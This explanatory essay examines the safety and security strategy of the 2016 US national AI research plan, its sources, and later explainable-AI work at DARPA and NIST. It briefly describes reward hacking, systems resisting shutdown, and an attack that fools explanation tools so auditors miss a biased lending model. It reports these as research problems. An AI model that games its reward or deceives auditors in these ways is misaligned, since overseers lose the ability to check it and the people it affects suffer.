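# The Safety and Security Strategy in the 2016 US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan

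## What was the 2016 plan and what force did it have?

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) was the first national plan for AI research funded by the US government. The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal departments, released it on 12 October 2016, in the last months of the Obama administration. The plan covers research in government laboratories and research that agencies fund elsewhere, such as in universities. It consists of seven strategies and two recommendations. Strategy 4, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", made AI safety a stated goal of federal research. The plan set out priorities but placed no duties on companies and gave no agency any money.

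### Who wrote it

The work began with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the President on science. Its director, then John Holdren, also manages the National Science and Technology Council. On 3 May 2016 OSTP announced a new council subcommittee on machine learning and artificial intelligence, and four public workshops. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduces the announcement by Ed Felten, then deputy US chief technology officer. Felten wrote mostly about benefits in medicine, education and transport, but also noted that AI systems "can behave in surprising ways" and that this made complex technologies harder to predict and control. The workshop in Pittsburgh on 28 June was on safety and control, according to the schedule in Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence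 Workshops and Working Group* (2016).

On 15 June the new subcommittee directed another subcommittee, which runs the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), to write a research plan. NITRD coordinates federal computing research. It dates from the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 and had 21 member agencies by October 2016. The agencies keep their own budgets, and NITRD helps them avoid gaps and duplication. Several of its working groups dealt with AI in 2016, but none focused mainly on it.

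NITRD formed a task force co-chaired by Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny. Parker headed the division for information and intelligent systems at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, mostly through grants to universities. Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies. The other members came from bodies such as NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

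Two other members represented agencies that matter for Strategy 4. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Defense Department, usually through fixed-term programmes with a technical goal. The plan presents one DARPA programme, on software assistants, as a success story. Its technology went into the start-up Siri in 2007 and into the iPhone after Apple bought the company in 2010. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement. It develops test methods and runs public evaluations in which research groups try their systems on the same data. More than 250 groups have taken part in its evaluation series for text search, which began in 1992.

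The task force had a little under four months. It drew on public meetings, published papers, and a White House budget office survey of all agencies that invest in information technology research. It also had the responses to a public request for information that OSTP issued in June. The White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports 161 responses.

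The plan came out alongside a broader policy report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which deals with regulation, jobs, fairness and weapons. The research plan sets no policy on how anyone may study or use AI, and it does not cover AI's effects on jobs or the economy. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), which represents academic computing researchers, remarked that the plan had received less press than the policy report.

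### The seven strategies

Strategy 1 is to make long-term investments in AI research, and Strategy 2 is to develop effective ways for people and AI systems to work together. Strategy 3 concerns the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI. Strategy 4 covers safety and security. Under it, the task force named five aims: explainability, trust, verification and validation, security against attack, and long-term safety with value alignment. Strategy 5 is to build shared public datasets and environments for training and testing. Strategy 6 is to measure AI technologies through standards and benchmarks, and Strategy 7 is to understand what research workforce the country needs.

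A diagram in the plan places Strategies 3 to 7 along the bottom as foundations for every kind of AI system. Above them is the basic research of Strategies 1 and 2, and above that are applications such as medicine and transport. The diagram therefore presents safety as something all AI research depends on, rather than as a separate field with its own applications. According to the caption, the numbering of the strategies does not rank them, but the surrounding text does emphasize some of them. It introduces long-term research as one of the most important federal priorities and describes the lack of methods for ensuring safe and predictable performance as "a critical gap in current AI technology".

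The strategies also overlap. To show that a system is safe, a researcher needs test data, which belongs to Strategy 5, and agreed measures, which belong to Strategy 6. Strategy 6 also lists safety among the subjects that need new standards. An agency could therefore do work that served Strategy 4 but file it under another strategy, which makes Strategy 4's effects harder to trace.

### Why these priorities

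The task force was instructed to focus on areas where industry was unlikely to invest. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the plan anticipated that company spending would keep growing, so agencies had little reason to pay for work companies would do anyway. One of the plan's stated assumptions was that some important research would get too little private money because of "the typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods".

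A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily keep from people who have not paid. Published research is an example. If one company publishes a general method for testing whether an AI system will fail in unfamiliar conditions, its competitors can use the method without paying, so each company would rather another did the work. The companion report by the National Science and Technology Council argues that basic research in general benefits everyone, while a single firm that funds it bears the cost and may wait many years for any return. The report cites economic studies that put total spending on research and development at a quarter to a half of the level that would be best for growth. Those studies cover the whole economy, so they cannot show which parts of AI research companies neglect.

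The argument applies to some parts of Strategy 4 better than others. A carmaker has its own reasons to want reliable driving software, since crashes drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. It has much less reason to pay for a theory of reliability that would serve every maker of learning systems, or for work on dangers that may be decades away. Strategy 4 does not make this distinction or estimate what companies were already spending on safety, so its premise remains an assumption. The assumption was widely shared. When the government asked for comments on the plan two years later, Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, quoted the passage on public goods with approval (New 2018).

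### From a priority to a grant

An aim in a White House plan, such as building AI systems that can explain their results, has to pass through roughly five stages before it becomes a new programme with new funding.

1. **Budget guidance.** OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tell agencies which kinds of research the President wants to see in their budgets.
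2. **Agency request.** An agency such as NSF works out what it would like to do and asks OMB for the money. OMB can cut or change the request before it goes into the President's budget.
3. **Appropriation.** Congress decides how much the agency actually gets, which may be more or less than the President proposed.
4. **Programme solicitation.** The agency publishes a call for proposals, which describes the research it wants and the sums on offer.
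5. **Award.** Researchers apply, the agency reviews the proposals, and it signs grants or contracts with the winners.

Three legal terms that go with these stages are easy to confuse. An *authorisation* is permission in law to spend. Through it, Congress sets up or continues a programme and often names a maximum sum, but provides no money. An *appropriation* is the law that provides the money. An *obligation* is money that an agency has legally committed, for instance by signing a grant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes an appropriation as one form of "budget authority", the legal power to enter into obligations that the government will later have to pay (GAO, 2005). If Congress authorises $50 million for research on explainable AI and then appropriates $30 million, the agency might sign grants worth $28 million before the year ends.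 A press release could describe any of these figures as "funding for explainable AI", but only the $28 million has been legally committed to research.

The plan comes before the first of the five stages. OSTP and OMB can cite it when they write guidance, and an agency can cite it when it defends a budget request, but it is neither an authorisation nor an appropriation.

The plan could also influence research without a new appropriation, because Congress tends to appropriate research money in large accounts and leave much of the choice of topics to the agency. A programme director who already has funds can issue a call on a new subject. Here the task force's membership may have mattered more than the text it produced. Parker headed an NSF division that funded AI research and Matheny ran a funding agency, so at least some of the people who wrote the priorities could act on them. This overlap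 also makes the plan's effect hard to judge. If NSF later funded research on a topic in the plan, the plan may have prompted the grant, or NSF's existing interests may have shaped the plan.

The plan's timing made it harder to influence spending through the budget process. The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal year 2017 was already eleven days old when the plan was published, and the next budget was the first that the plan could have influenced from the start. The President sends a proposed budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, after which agencies submit detailed justifications and testify before committees, according to GAO's *Federal Budget Formulation and Appropriation Processes* (2005). By February 2017 a different President was in office. Congress can also cause delays. If it has not finished the regular spending bills by 1 October, it may pass a stopgap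 law called a continuing resolution, which GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005) lists among the main types of appropriation act. These laws usually hold agencies to about the previous year's spending and leave little room for new programmes.

### How binding it was

The plan states that it does not define research agendas for individual agencies. It sets objectives for the executive branch, which agencies pursue as far as their missions, legal powers and budgets allow. NITRD's two chairs repeated the point in the letter of 13 October that accompanied the plan. Strategy 4 has no budget, deadline or measurable target, and it assigns none of its five aims to a specific agency. The plan does not require agencies to report on their safety work, and it sets no consequences for agencies that do none.

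MITRE (2018), a non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, argued that this wording had limited the plan's effectiveness. It thought all seven strategies were still worth pursuing, but that the council had given up its main source of influence. MITRE said the council has the most effect when it writes a solid plan for the whole government and staff at OSTP and OMB hold agencies to that plan during budgeting. If agencies are told to carry on with their own priorities, the council can only follow events and report on them. MITRE therefore wanted the next edition to replace ideals with specific outcomes and give each outcome a lead agency, and it wanted OSTP and OMB to check agencies' budget requests against the plan.

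This is an informed judgement about how the council works, and MITRE did not name any AI project that the soft wording had prevented. The wording was soft because Congress gives each agency its mission and money, and an interagency council cannot overrule either. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* reports that some experts think the council has too little authority over the science agencies in general, so the problem was not limited to AI. Still, the White House could have carried out MITRE's main remedies itself. Naming a lead agency for AI verification, for example, would have needed no new law and would have given Congress and the public someone to ask about progress.

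The plan left the practical arrangements for later and closed with two recommendations about them. Recommendation 1 was that agencies should work through NITRD to develop an implementation framework for Strategies 1 to 6, which include safety and security. The framework was to help agencies plan together while respecting each one's mission and budget. The plan added that new funding programmes "may need to be established" on the basis of the framework, and that NITRD should consider forming a working group on AI. Elsewhere, the plan said that implementation would require detailed roadmaps, which it did not supply. Recommendation 2 was a study of the AI research workforce, to go with Strategy 7, because there were reports of a shortage of experts but no official data.

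The interagency working group on AI research and development was in place by June 2019, according to slides from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2019). The slides describe it as a "community of practice" for AI experts from across the agencies. The officials with authority over research budgets sat on a different body, the subcommittee on machine learning and AI.

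## What did the safety and security strategy say?

The National Science and Technology Council set out Strategy 4 in about three pages of the 2016 plan, giving a goal, four reasons why AI systems can be dangerous, and five aims for research. Many of the ideas also appear in works that the task force cited in footnotes, mainly a military presentation and four publications by AI researchers.

### Assurance before widespread use

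The strategy opens by calling for assurance, before an AI system goes into widespread use, that it will operate "safely and securely, in a controlled manner". In engineering, assurance means confidence justified by evidence, such as test results or mathematical proofs. That evidence has to exist before release, so a good record afterward would come too late. The plan's executive summary is stricter, requiring that the system also operate in a well-defined and well-understood way. Few deep learning systems of 2016 could have met that standard, since the task force described their algorithms as opaque to users.

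Strategy 4 does not specify who should give the assurance, how strong the evidence should be or how much use counts as widespread. An aircraft regulator has to settle questions like these before it can approve anything. The task force concluded only that good methods for providing assurance were lacking and that agencies should therefore fund research on them.

### Four sources of danger

**Complex and uncertain environments.** An AI system may face more situations than anyone can test. Suppose a delivery robot's situation depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether a door is open. That gives 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion, and testing them at one per second would take 34 years. Designers also overlook some conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors and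 then moves to an office. It might use chemicals that are too harsh for an office or, having never encountered a pet, wash one with soap. A learning system in an unfamiliar setting may also wrongly rate its own performance as good, so its users get no warning.

In Strategy 4, **emergent behaviour** refers to the behaviour of systems that keep learning after release. Much of what these systems later do depends on experience that nobody supervised, so designers may find it hard to predict. The cleaning robot might keep experimenting with ways to mop after a customer has bought it, and Amodei and colleagues point out that it could try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Factory tests are poor evidence of how the robot will behave after a year of such learning.

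**Goal misspecification** occurs when programmers give a system a goal that differs from the one they had in mind. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The robot works as programmed, but its goal should have been a clean floor.

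**Human-machine interaction.** A system's safety can depend on how people respond to it. *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) mentions airline accidents linked to misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots. Pilots who have not been watching closely lack a detailed picture of the situation and can make poor decisions, even if the autopilot worked properly until then.

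These are all ways accidents can happen, and none involves an attacker, although the task force introduced the list as "safety and security challenges" and made security one of its research aims.

### Five research aims

The task force called for more investment in five areas:

- **Explainability and transparency:** researchers should develop systems that can explain the reasons for their results to users.
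- **Trust:** designers should make systems accurate, reliable and easy to use, and operators should train enough to understand a system's limits.
- **Verification and validation:** researchers need new methods to show that a system meets its formal specification and its users' operational needs.
- **Security against attacks:** AI in critical systems should withstand deliberate attacks, including attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data.
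- **Long-term safety and value alignment:** researchers should find ways to keep systems safe if they become able to make substantial changes to their own software.

The descriptions are uneven, and none has more than six sentences. The one on trust is the longest, at about 170 words, and also the vaguest. Much of it concerns user interfaces and operator training, and it ends with a call for principles and policies for studying best practices. The description of long-term safety has only two sentences but includes four research topics: systems that monitor their own behaviour, ways to confine a system during evaluation, value learning, and "value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification".

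The strategy's aims do not match the dangers very well either. Even a vacuum cleaner can have a misspecified goal, yet value learning, the most direct remedy the strategy proposes, appears only under long-term safety, where the stated concern is software that rewrites itself. Validation could catch some wrong goals much earlier, because it compares a system with what its users need. But a vacuum cleaner that pursues the wrong goal is not malfunctioning, and the passage on validation is mostly about detecting, diagnosing and repairing malfunctions.

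Strategy 4 is about making AI itself safe and secure, but its two examples of government work show AI protecting other systems. One is a NASA method from 2003 for spotting anomalies in equipment, which the agency used on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing it in a C-130 military transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. The other is a DARPA contest in which AI agents analysed and countered cyber attacks.

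### Two traditions

The strategy combines two bodies of work. Engineers of aircraft and weapons had long needed evidence that a machine met its requirements before it entered service. Researchers in the much younger field of AI safety were also concerned with what happens if the requirements are wrong, or if a system becomes able to change its own goals. The task force cited both bodies of work, but it attached the main citations to general statements, so the best way to tell what it took from each source is to compare the source's content and wording with the strategy's.

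#### The military source

The task force cited *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a presentation at a defence industry conference, for its list of dangers. Jon Bornstein led the group that coordinated the Defense Department's research on autonomous systems. One of his slides lists four hard problems in testing these systems: too many possible decisions to examine, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour, and the handover between operator and machine. The task force combined the first two into a single danger and kept the other two.

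Strategy 4 changed the meaning of "emergent behaviour". On Bornstein's slide, the term covers unintended consequences of interactions between systems. The 2010 stock market "flash crash" is a possible example, since rapid automated trading contributed to it, as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. In Strategy 4, the term refers to the behaviour of a system that learns after release, a concern Bornstein listed separately, among the field's enduring gaps. The change left the strategy without a clear place for harm that arises when individually well-tested systems affect one another.

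The two traditions differ most on goal misspecification, which does not appear on Bornstein's slide. Russell and colleagues explain the problem using the general form of a verification result: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Such a result can be correct and still fail to guarantee good behaviour. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, as when a car that engineers verified for dry roads meets ice. Military testers knew this problem well. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement, as it was for the vacuum cleaner, and a system can then pass every test against ψ and still do something its owners dislike. Russell and colleagues add that nobody can verify ψ itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

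The older methods were also hard to apply to machine learning. Amodei and colleagues admired work that had formally verified the entire federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, but noted that such verification is often not feasible for modern learning systems.

#### The AI safety sources

The article by Russell and colleagues is the closest to the strategy as a whole. It drew on a 2015 conference and was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It divides research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. The first three became part of the strategy's aims, with validity renamed validation, but control did not. In the article, control meant people's ability to correct a system that is already running, and it included research on systems that would not resist being switched off. This idea appears in Strategy 4 only in the passage on trust,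 which notes that people tend to trust machines when they can take back control.

Russell and colleagues also pointed out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful system of formal logic cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable. This matters if an AI system has to check a new version of itself that reasons in the same way. The researchers did not know whether anyone could get around the problem. The strategy nevertheless calls for frameworks that are "provably" resistant to self-modification, without mentioning that such a proof might be impossible.

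*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, the month in which work on the plan began. It lists five problems that researchers could already study by experiment:

- **Side effects:** a robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish its task.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** a system has to behave well even though people can check only a few of its decisions.
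- **Safe exploration:** a robot has to try new methods without trying disastrous ones.
- **Distributional shift:** a system has to cope with conditions that differ from those in its training.

Strategy 4 does not name any of these problems. It covers some of them in broader terms, since side effects and reward hacking both result from a badly chosen goal. It includes nothing equivalent to scalable oversight, which is a substantial omission because even people who know exactly what they want may be unable to check every result. The task force also left out the paper's suggestions for experiments, such as training a speech recognition system to detect when noise or an unfamiliar accent was making it unreliable. An agency could have turned that into a call for proposals far more easily than a general request for reliable systems.

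Strategy 4 is broader than the paper in one respect, though, because it includes the danger from human-machine interaction, as the military presentation does. Amodei and colleagues sorted problems by where the technical design process had gone wrong, so their list has no category for operators who misunderstand a working system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real cases, focusing particularly on what such frameworks fail to address.

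The task force borrowed most clearly from Dietterich and Horvitz, who proposed "self-monitoring architectures", in which one process monitors the rest of the system and checks that its behaviour fits the designer's intentions. The task force used the same term with almost the same definition, but put these designs under long-term safety, as a precaution against self-improving AI. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted them for near-term systems such as automated vehicles and home robots, which must handle surprising inputs. They doubted that AI could improve itself in a runaway "intelligence explosion", because this conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms, but they still wanted researchers to study the possibility.

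Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey reviews proposals for preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. Strategy 4 includes two proposals that they considered promising, confinement and value learning. It omits two others, regulation and merging people with machines. The plan covered research and set no policy, so it could hardly include regulation. Its approach is closest to a proposal that they attribute to McGinnis, who argued that the government should fund research into safe general AI and should not try to regulate its development. The task force also used more cautious language than Sotala and Yampolskiy did. The word "catastrophic" appears in Strategy 4 only in a footnote, as part of their survey's title.

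### The border with ethics and standards

Strategy 3, on ethics, includes research that would fit just as well under safety. It covers how a system could represent values, and how training data could show it the preferred behaviour in hard moral cases. It also covers "ethical architectures", designs that build ethical limits into a system. One option is a separate monitor that assesses the operational system's actions on legal or ethical grounds, which is very similar to the self-monitoring in Strategy 4. Another is safety engineering, which aims for designs that cannot harm people, without relying on moral reasoning by the machine. For this, the task force cited a different work by Yampolskiy, who considered machine ethics the wrong approach.

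Broadly, Strategy 3 is about which values a system should follow, and Strategy 4 is about whether it will do what its designers intended. A researcher who works on value alignment needs answers to both questions. Transparency appears in both strategies, but for different reasons. In Strategy 3, it allows people to examine a system for bias, while the main example in Strategy 4 is a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis.

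The plan deals with measurement in Strategy 6, where the task force asked for standards on hazard analysis and on controlling emergent behaviour, as well as metrics for trust, risk and explainability. Strategy 6 also contains a practical incentive that Strategy 4 lacks. Agencies could include AI standards in their requests for proposals, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to meet them. However, most kinds of AI did not yet have such standards.

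### The lack of priorities and measures

Strategy 4 has weaknesses as a guide to what agencies should do. It sets no deadlines or measurable targets, and it does not rank its aims. An official with money for one project could not tell from it whether explainable medical software matters more than confining self-improving systems. An auditor would also have trouble using it, because it calls for systems that explain their results but includes no test of whether an explanation is good enough.

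The main reply, and a good one, is that a coordinating plan should leave such choices to agencies. NASA needs dependable flight systems and the National Institutes of Health needs dependable medical ones, so a single ranking might suit neither. A deadline for value learning would have been a guess, given how little research existed. The council still left these choices to agencies in the 2019 update, whose covering letter again leaves specific research agendas out of the plan.

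Yet Bornstein's presentation shows that a coordinating document can be more specific. It puts the 2015 budget for autonomy research at $149 million, names leads for each technical area, and divides the work into stages. For testing, the middle stage includes standard metrics for autonomous systems, and the final stage is a complete assurance argument that combines evidence from design through to testing. In testimony to Congress, the Air Force (2015) described the roadmap as a result of coordination with the other military services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

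The comparison has limits, because the services all belong to one department, while the agencies behind the 2016 plan have separate missions and budgets. This difference can explain why Strategy 4 has no budget or deadlines, but it is a weaker excuse for the lack of priorities and measures. The White House subcommittee that commissioned the plan had asked for "a clear set of R&D priorities", and NITRD's chairs, in their covering letter for the National Science and Technology Council, presented the plan as a way to track progress. The task force could have said that research on badly specified goals was more urgent than research on self-modifying systems, or described a successful test of explainability, without telling any agency how to spend its money.

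## What came of the call for explainable AI?

Explainability and trust are the first two of Strategy 4's five research aims. They overlap, because a user who can see why a system gave an answer can better judge whether to rely on it. Two agencies with members on the task force later took up explainability. DARPA began a four-year research programme in 2017, and NIST published a set of principles in 2021. AI companies now do much of the work, and they focus more on finding out how large models work internally than on explaining single decisions to users.

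### What the task force asked for

NITRD's task force wanted AI systems to explain their results, so that a doctor, for example, could justify a diagnosis. It acknowledged that some techniques, such as decision trees, have explanations built in. A decision tree is a series of questions (is the patient's temperature above 38°C? is the patient over 65?) that a doctor can follow to the answer. But the task force considered such techniques "generally less accurate". It concluded that researchers must develop transparent systems that are "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results".

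Read literally, "intrinsically" rules out using a separate program to examine and explain a finished system, but much of the later research did this.

On trust, the task force listed five properties of complex systems that people widely trust, such as the manual controls of a vehicle:

- **Transparent:** the user can see how the system operates.
- **Credible:** the user accepts the system's outputs.
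- **Auditable:** people can evaluate the system.
- **Reliable:** the system acts as the user intended.
- **Recoverable:** the user can take back control.

Credibility is an odd item on this list because users can accept outputs that are wrong. If a hospital system recommends the wrong dose and the doctors accept it, the system is credible by this definition. The task force also wanted accurate systems, but it gave researchers no way to tell whether users' trust was deserved.

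The National Science and Technology Council kept both aims under Strategy 4 in the 2019 update, but the 2023 update moved explainability to another strategy.

### Three ways to explain a model

**Readable models** are simple enough for a person to follow. A formula might price a house at $50,000 plus $150 per square foot, minus $1,000 for each year of age. Anyone can work out its predictions by hand, so the model needs no separate explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), calls these models "self-interpretable".

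**After-the-fact explanations** come from a second tool, which often needs only to send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. A popular tool called LIME takes one decision, tries many similar inputs, and fits a simple model to the results. It blacks out patches of a photograph to see which ones affect the decision. Other tools colour each pixel by its contribution to the result, or look for a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra $3,000 of income on a loan application.

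Another popular tool, SHAP, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the model's input features and the payoff is its output. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk score of 0.2 with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both. The method adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

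| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The credits add up to 0.6, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. This makes them easy to report, but they don't show whether one feature's effect depends on the other. A doctor who saw only the credits could not tell this model from one that gives 0.6 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.8 with both, because the credits would again be 0.4 and 0.2. In that second model each feature always adds the same amount, whereas in the original A matters more when B is present.

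A model usually needs a value for every feature, so SHAP represents "without A" by substituting a default value for A, and a different default can give different credits. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features, since 20 features have more than a million combinations.

Researchers usually use "interpretability" to mean studying a network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its most prominent branch, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations that produce a model's behaviour. In one basic technique, activation patching, a researcher might run a language model on "The capital of France is" and again on "The capital of Italy is", recording the numbers that pass through its parts. The researcher then repeats the French run, but replaces the numbers in one part with those from the Italian run.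 If the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome, that part helps carry the information about the country.

Patching many parts in this way can reveal a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Researchers check a circuit by testing whether the behaviour gets worse when they disable the circuit, and whether the circuit can reproduce the behaviour when they disrupt everything else. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

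### DARPA's programme

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017, after the plan came out in October 2016, but the plan probably did not cause it. DARPA had described the programme's goals and methods in a call for proposals earlier that year. The programme may instead have influenced the plan, since the task force included a DARPA member.

The main account of the design is *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, which was the programme's official evaluator. They had in mind users who depend on an AI system but did not build it, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether a flagged video is worth pursuing. Gunning's 2017 programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions such a user might ask, including "When do you fail?" and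 "How do I correct an error?"

Universities such as Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Rutgers, and research companies such as SRI and Raytheon BBN, led eleven teams that built systems. Five teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems such as simulated vehicles, and three on both. DARPA encouraged three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn features people can recognise, building more structured models, and fitting an approximate model to an opaque one. Raytheon BBN's team, for example, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, and used the matches to explain why a network had labelled an object a bicycle.

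A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) presents the team's review of the very large literature on what makes an explanation good. The team also helped the Naval Research Laboratory write the framework for testing the other teams' systems.

#### How the teams tested explanations

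The framework called for experiments in which people did a task under four conditions:

1. the new system with its explanations switched off
2. the new system with full explanations
3. the new system with partial explanations
4. a leading conventional system that could not explain itself

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, because both use the same model. Partial explanations help show which part of an explanation produces the effect. The conventional system is a check on whether making a model explainable made it less useful.

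Researchers measured how users rated the explanations, how well users could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. This last measure, which DARPA called "appropriate trust", corrected the weakness in the task force's idea of credibility by counting a user's rejection of a bad recommendation as a success.

#### What the programme found

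Matt Turek of DARPA summed up the results in 2021. By then, according to his *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the teams' studies had involved about 12,700 people. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need them, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse.

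Turek's clearest result on trust came from work on self-driving cars at Berkeley, where letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. But higher trust is only desirable if the system deserves it, and Turek did not say in his summary whether users had become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Earlier experiments by the Rutgers team were more encouraging on this point. Gunning and Aha report that explanations helped people judge accurately how far to trust a model's predictions about familiar kinds of images.

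Rutgers also worked with GE Healthcare on the kind of case the task force had used as its example. Their system classified chest images for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and explained each result by showing similar images from its training data. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. So the explanations gave them a good understanding of the algorithm, but a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis needs to know whether the lung has collapsed.

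About 85% of the participants were in unsupervised studies, some of them through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. This allowed large samples, but an online worker has less at stake than an analyst or a pilot and probably knows less about the task. Results also may not carry over from one task to another. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), whose team at Charles River Analytics took part in the programme, concluded that explanations must be closely tailored to the situation.

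The programme produced some technical gains. One Berkeley technique used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and corrected some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird images and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The improvement is modest, but it means that work on explanation does not have to reduce accuracy.

### NIST's four principles

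In September 2021 NIST took up a question that Strategy 4 had left open, what makes an explanation good enough, and divided it into four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

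The first principle sets no standard of quality, so even a false or incomprehensible explanation satisfies it. The third applies to the explanation rather than the decision, because a system can make a correct diagnosis and give a false account of how it got there. The fourth would apply if someone gave a bird classifier a picture of an apple. The classifier should report that there is no bird in the picture rather than name the closest species.

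Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the principles can conflict. A complete account of a neural network would be accurate but useless to most patients, while a one-sentence summary might be clear but omit most of what happened. They also note that not every AI system needs to provide explanations.

Auditors can test systems against the principles. To find out whether an explanation is meaningful, a researcher can ask people to use it to predict the system's output on a new case. To check its accuracy, the researcher can delete the parts of an image that the explanation marks as important and see whether the system's answer changes. But NIST set no pass marks, and it found little work on how to evaluate knowledge limits, although a doctor needs to know when a system can't handle a case reliably.

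### Explanations that mislead

A convincing explanation can be false, and a developer can make it so deliberately. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack devised by Slack and colleagues against explanation tools like LIME, which test a model on slightly altered inputs. If a lender's model rejected applicants because of their race, the lender could add a component that recognises the altered inputs and applies a harmless rule to them. Real applicants would still get the biased decisions, but an auditor using the tool would see the harmless rule.

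Honest developers can get bad explanations too, because many methods that highlight important pixels are unstable. A small change to an image can greatly change which pixels they highlight.

Even a correct explanation does not always help people decide well. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped. The explanations made participants more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse. The participants were stand-ins for real conference organisers, so the experiment cannot show how experts would have done.

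Inattention may be part of the reason. In an online study, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025) were surprised that many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. If doctors are equally hurried, a longer explanation will not protect patients from a wrong diagnosis.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that most explanations describe how an AI system reached its recommendation, whereas people need help checking whether the recommendation is right. Only explanations that help with checking tend to make a person and an AI system perform better together than either would alone. For example, a legal research tool's answer is hard to check if the tool lists the words that most influenced it, but a lawyer can look up the source if the tool quotes the relevant sentence of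 a statute and gives the page. This argument also fits DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, because those are the cases in which checking is useful.

These results undermine the assumption that adding an explanation makes a system safer, which researchers have been slow to test. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and concluded that evaluation in the field was still too technical and paid too little attention to what users need. Engineers can still use after-the-fact explanations to find faults in a model, and sometimes there is no readable alternative.

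### The dispute over accuracy

One way to avoid false explanations is to use a model that people can read directly, so that it needs no separate explanation. The task force objected that such models are less accurate, and DARPA began from a similar view. Gunning and Aha wrote of an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and illustrated it with a graph that placed deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The graph, which they called "notional", showed what researchers believed rather than measured results.

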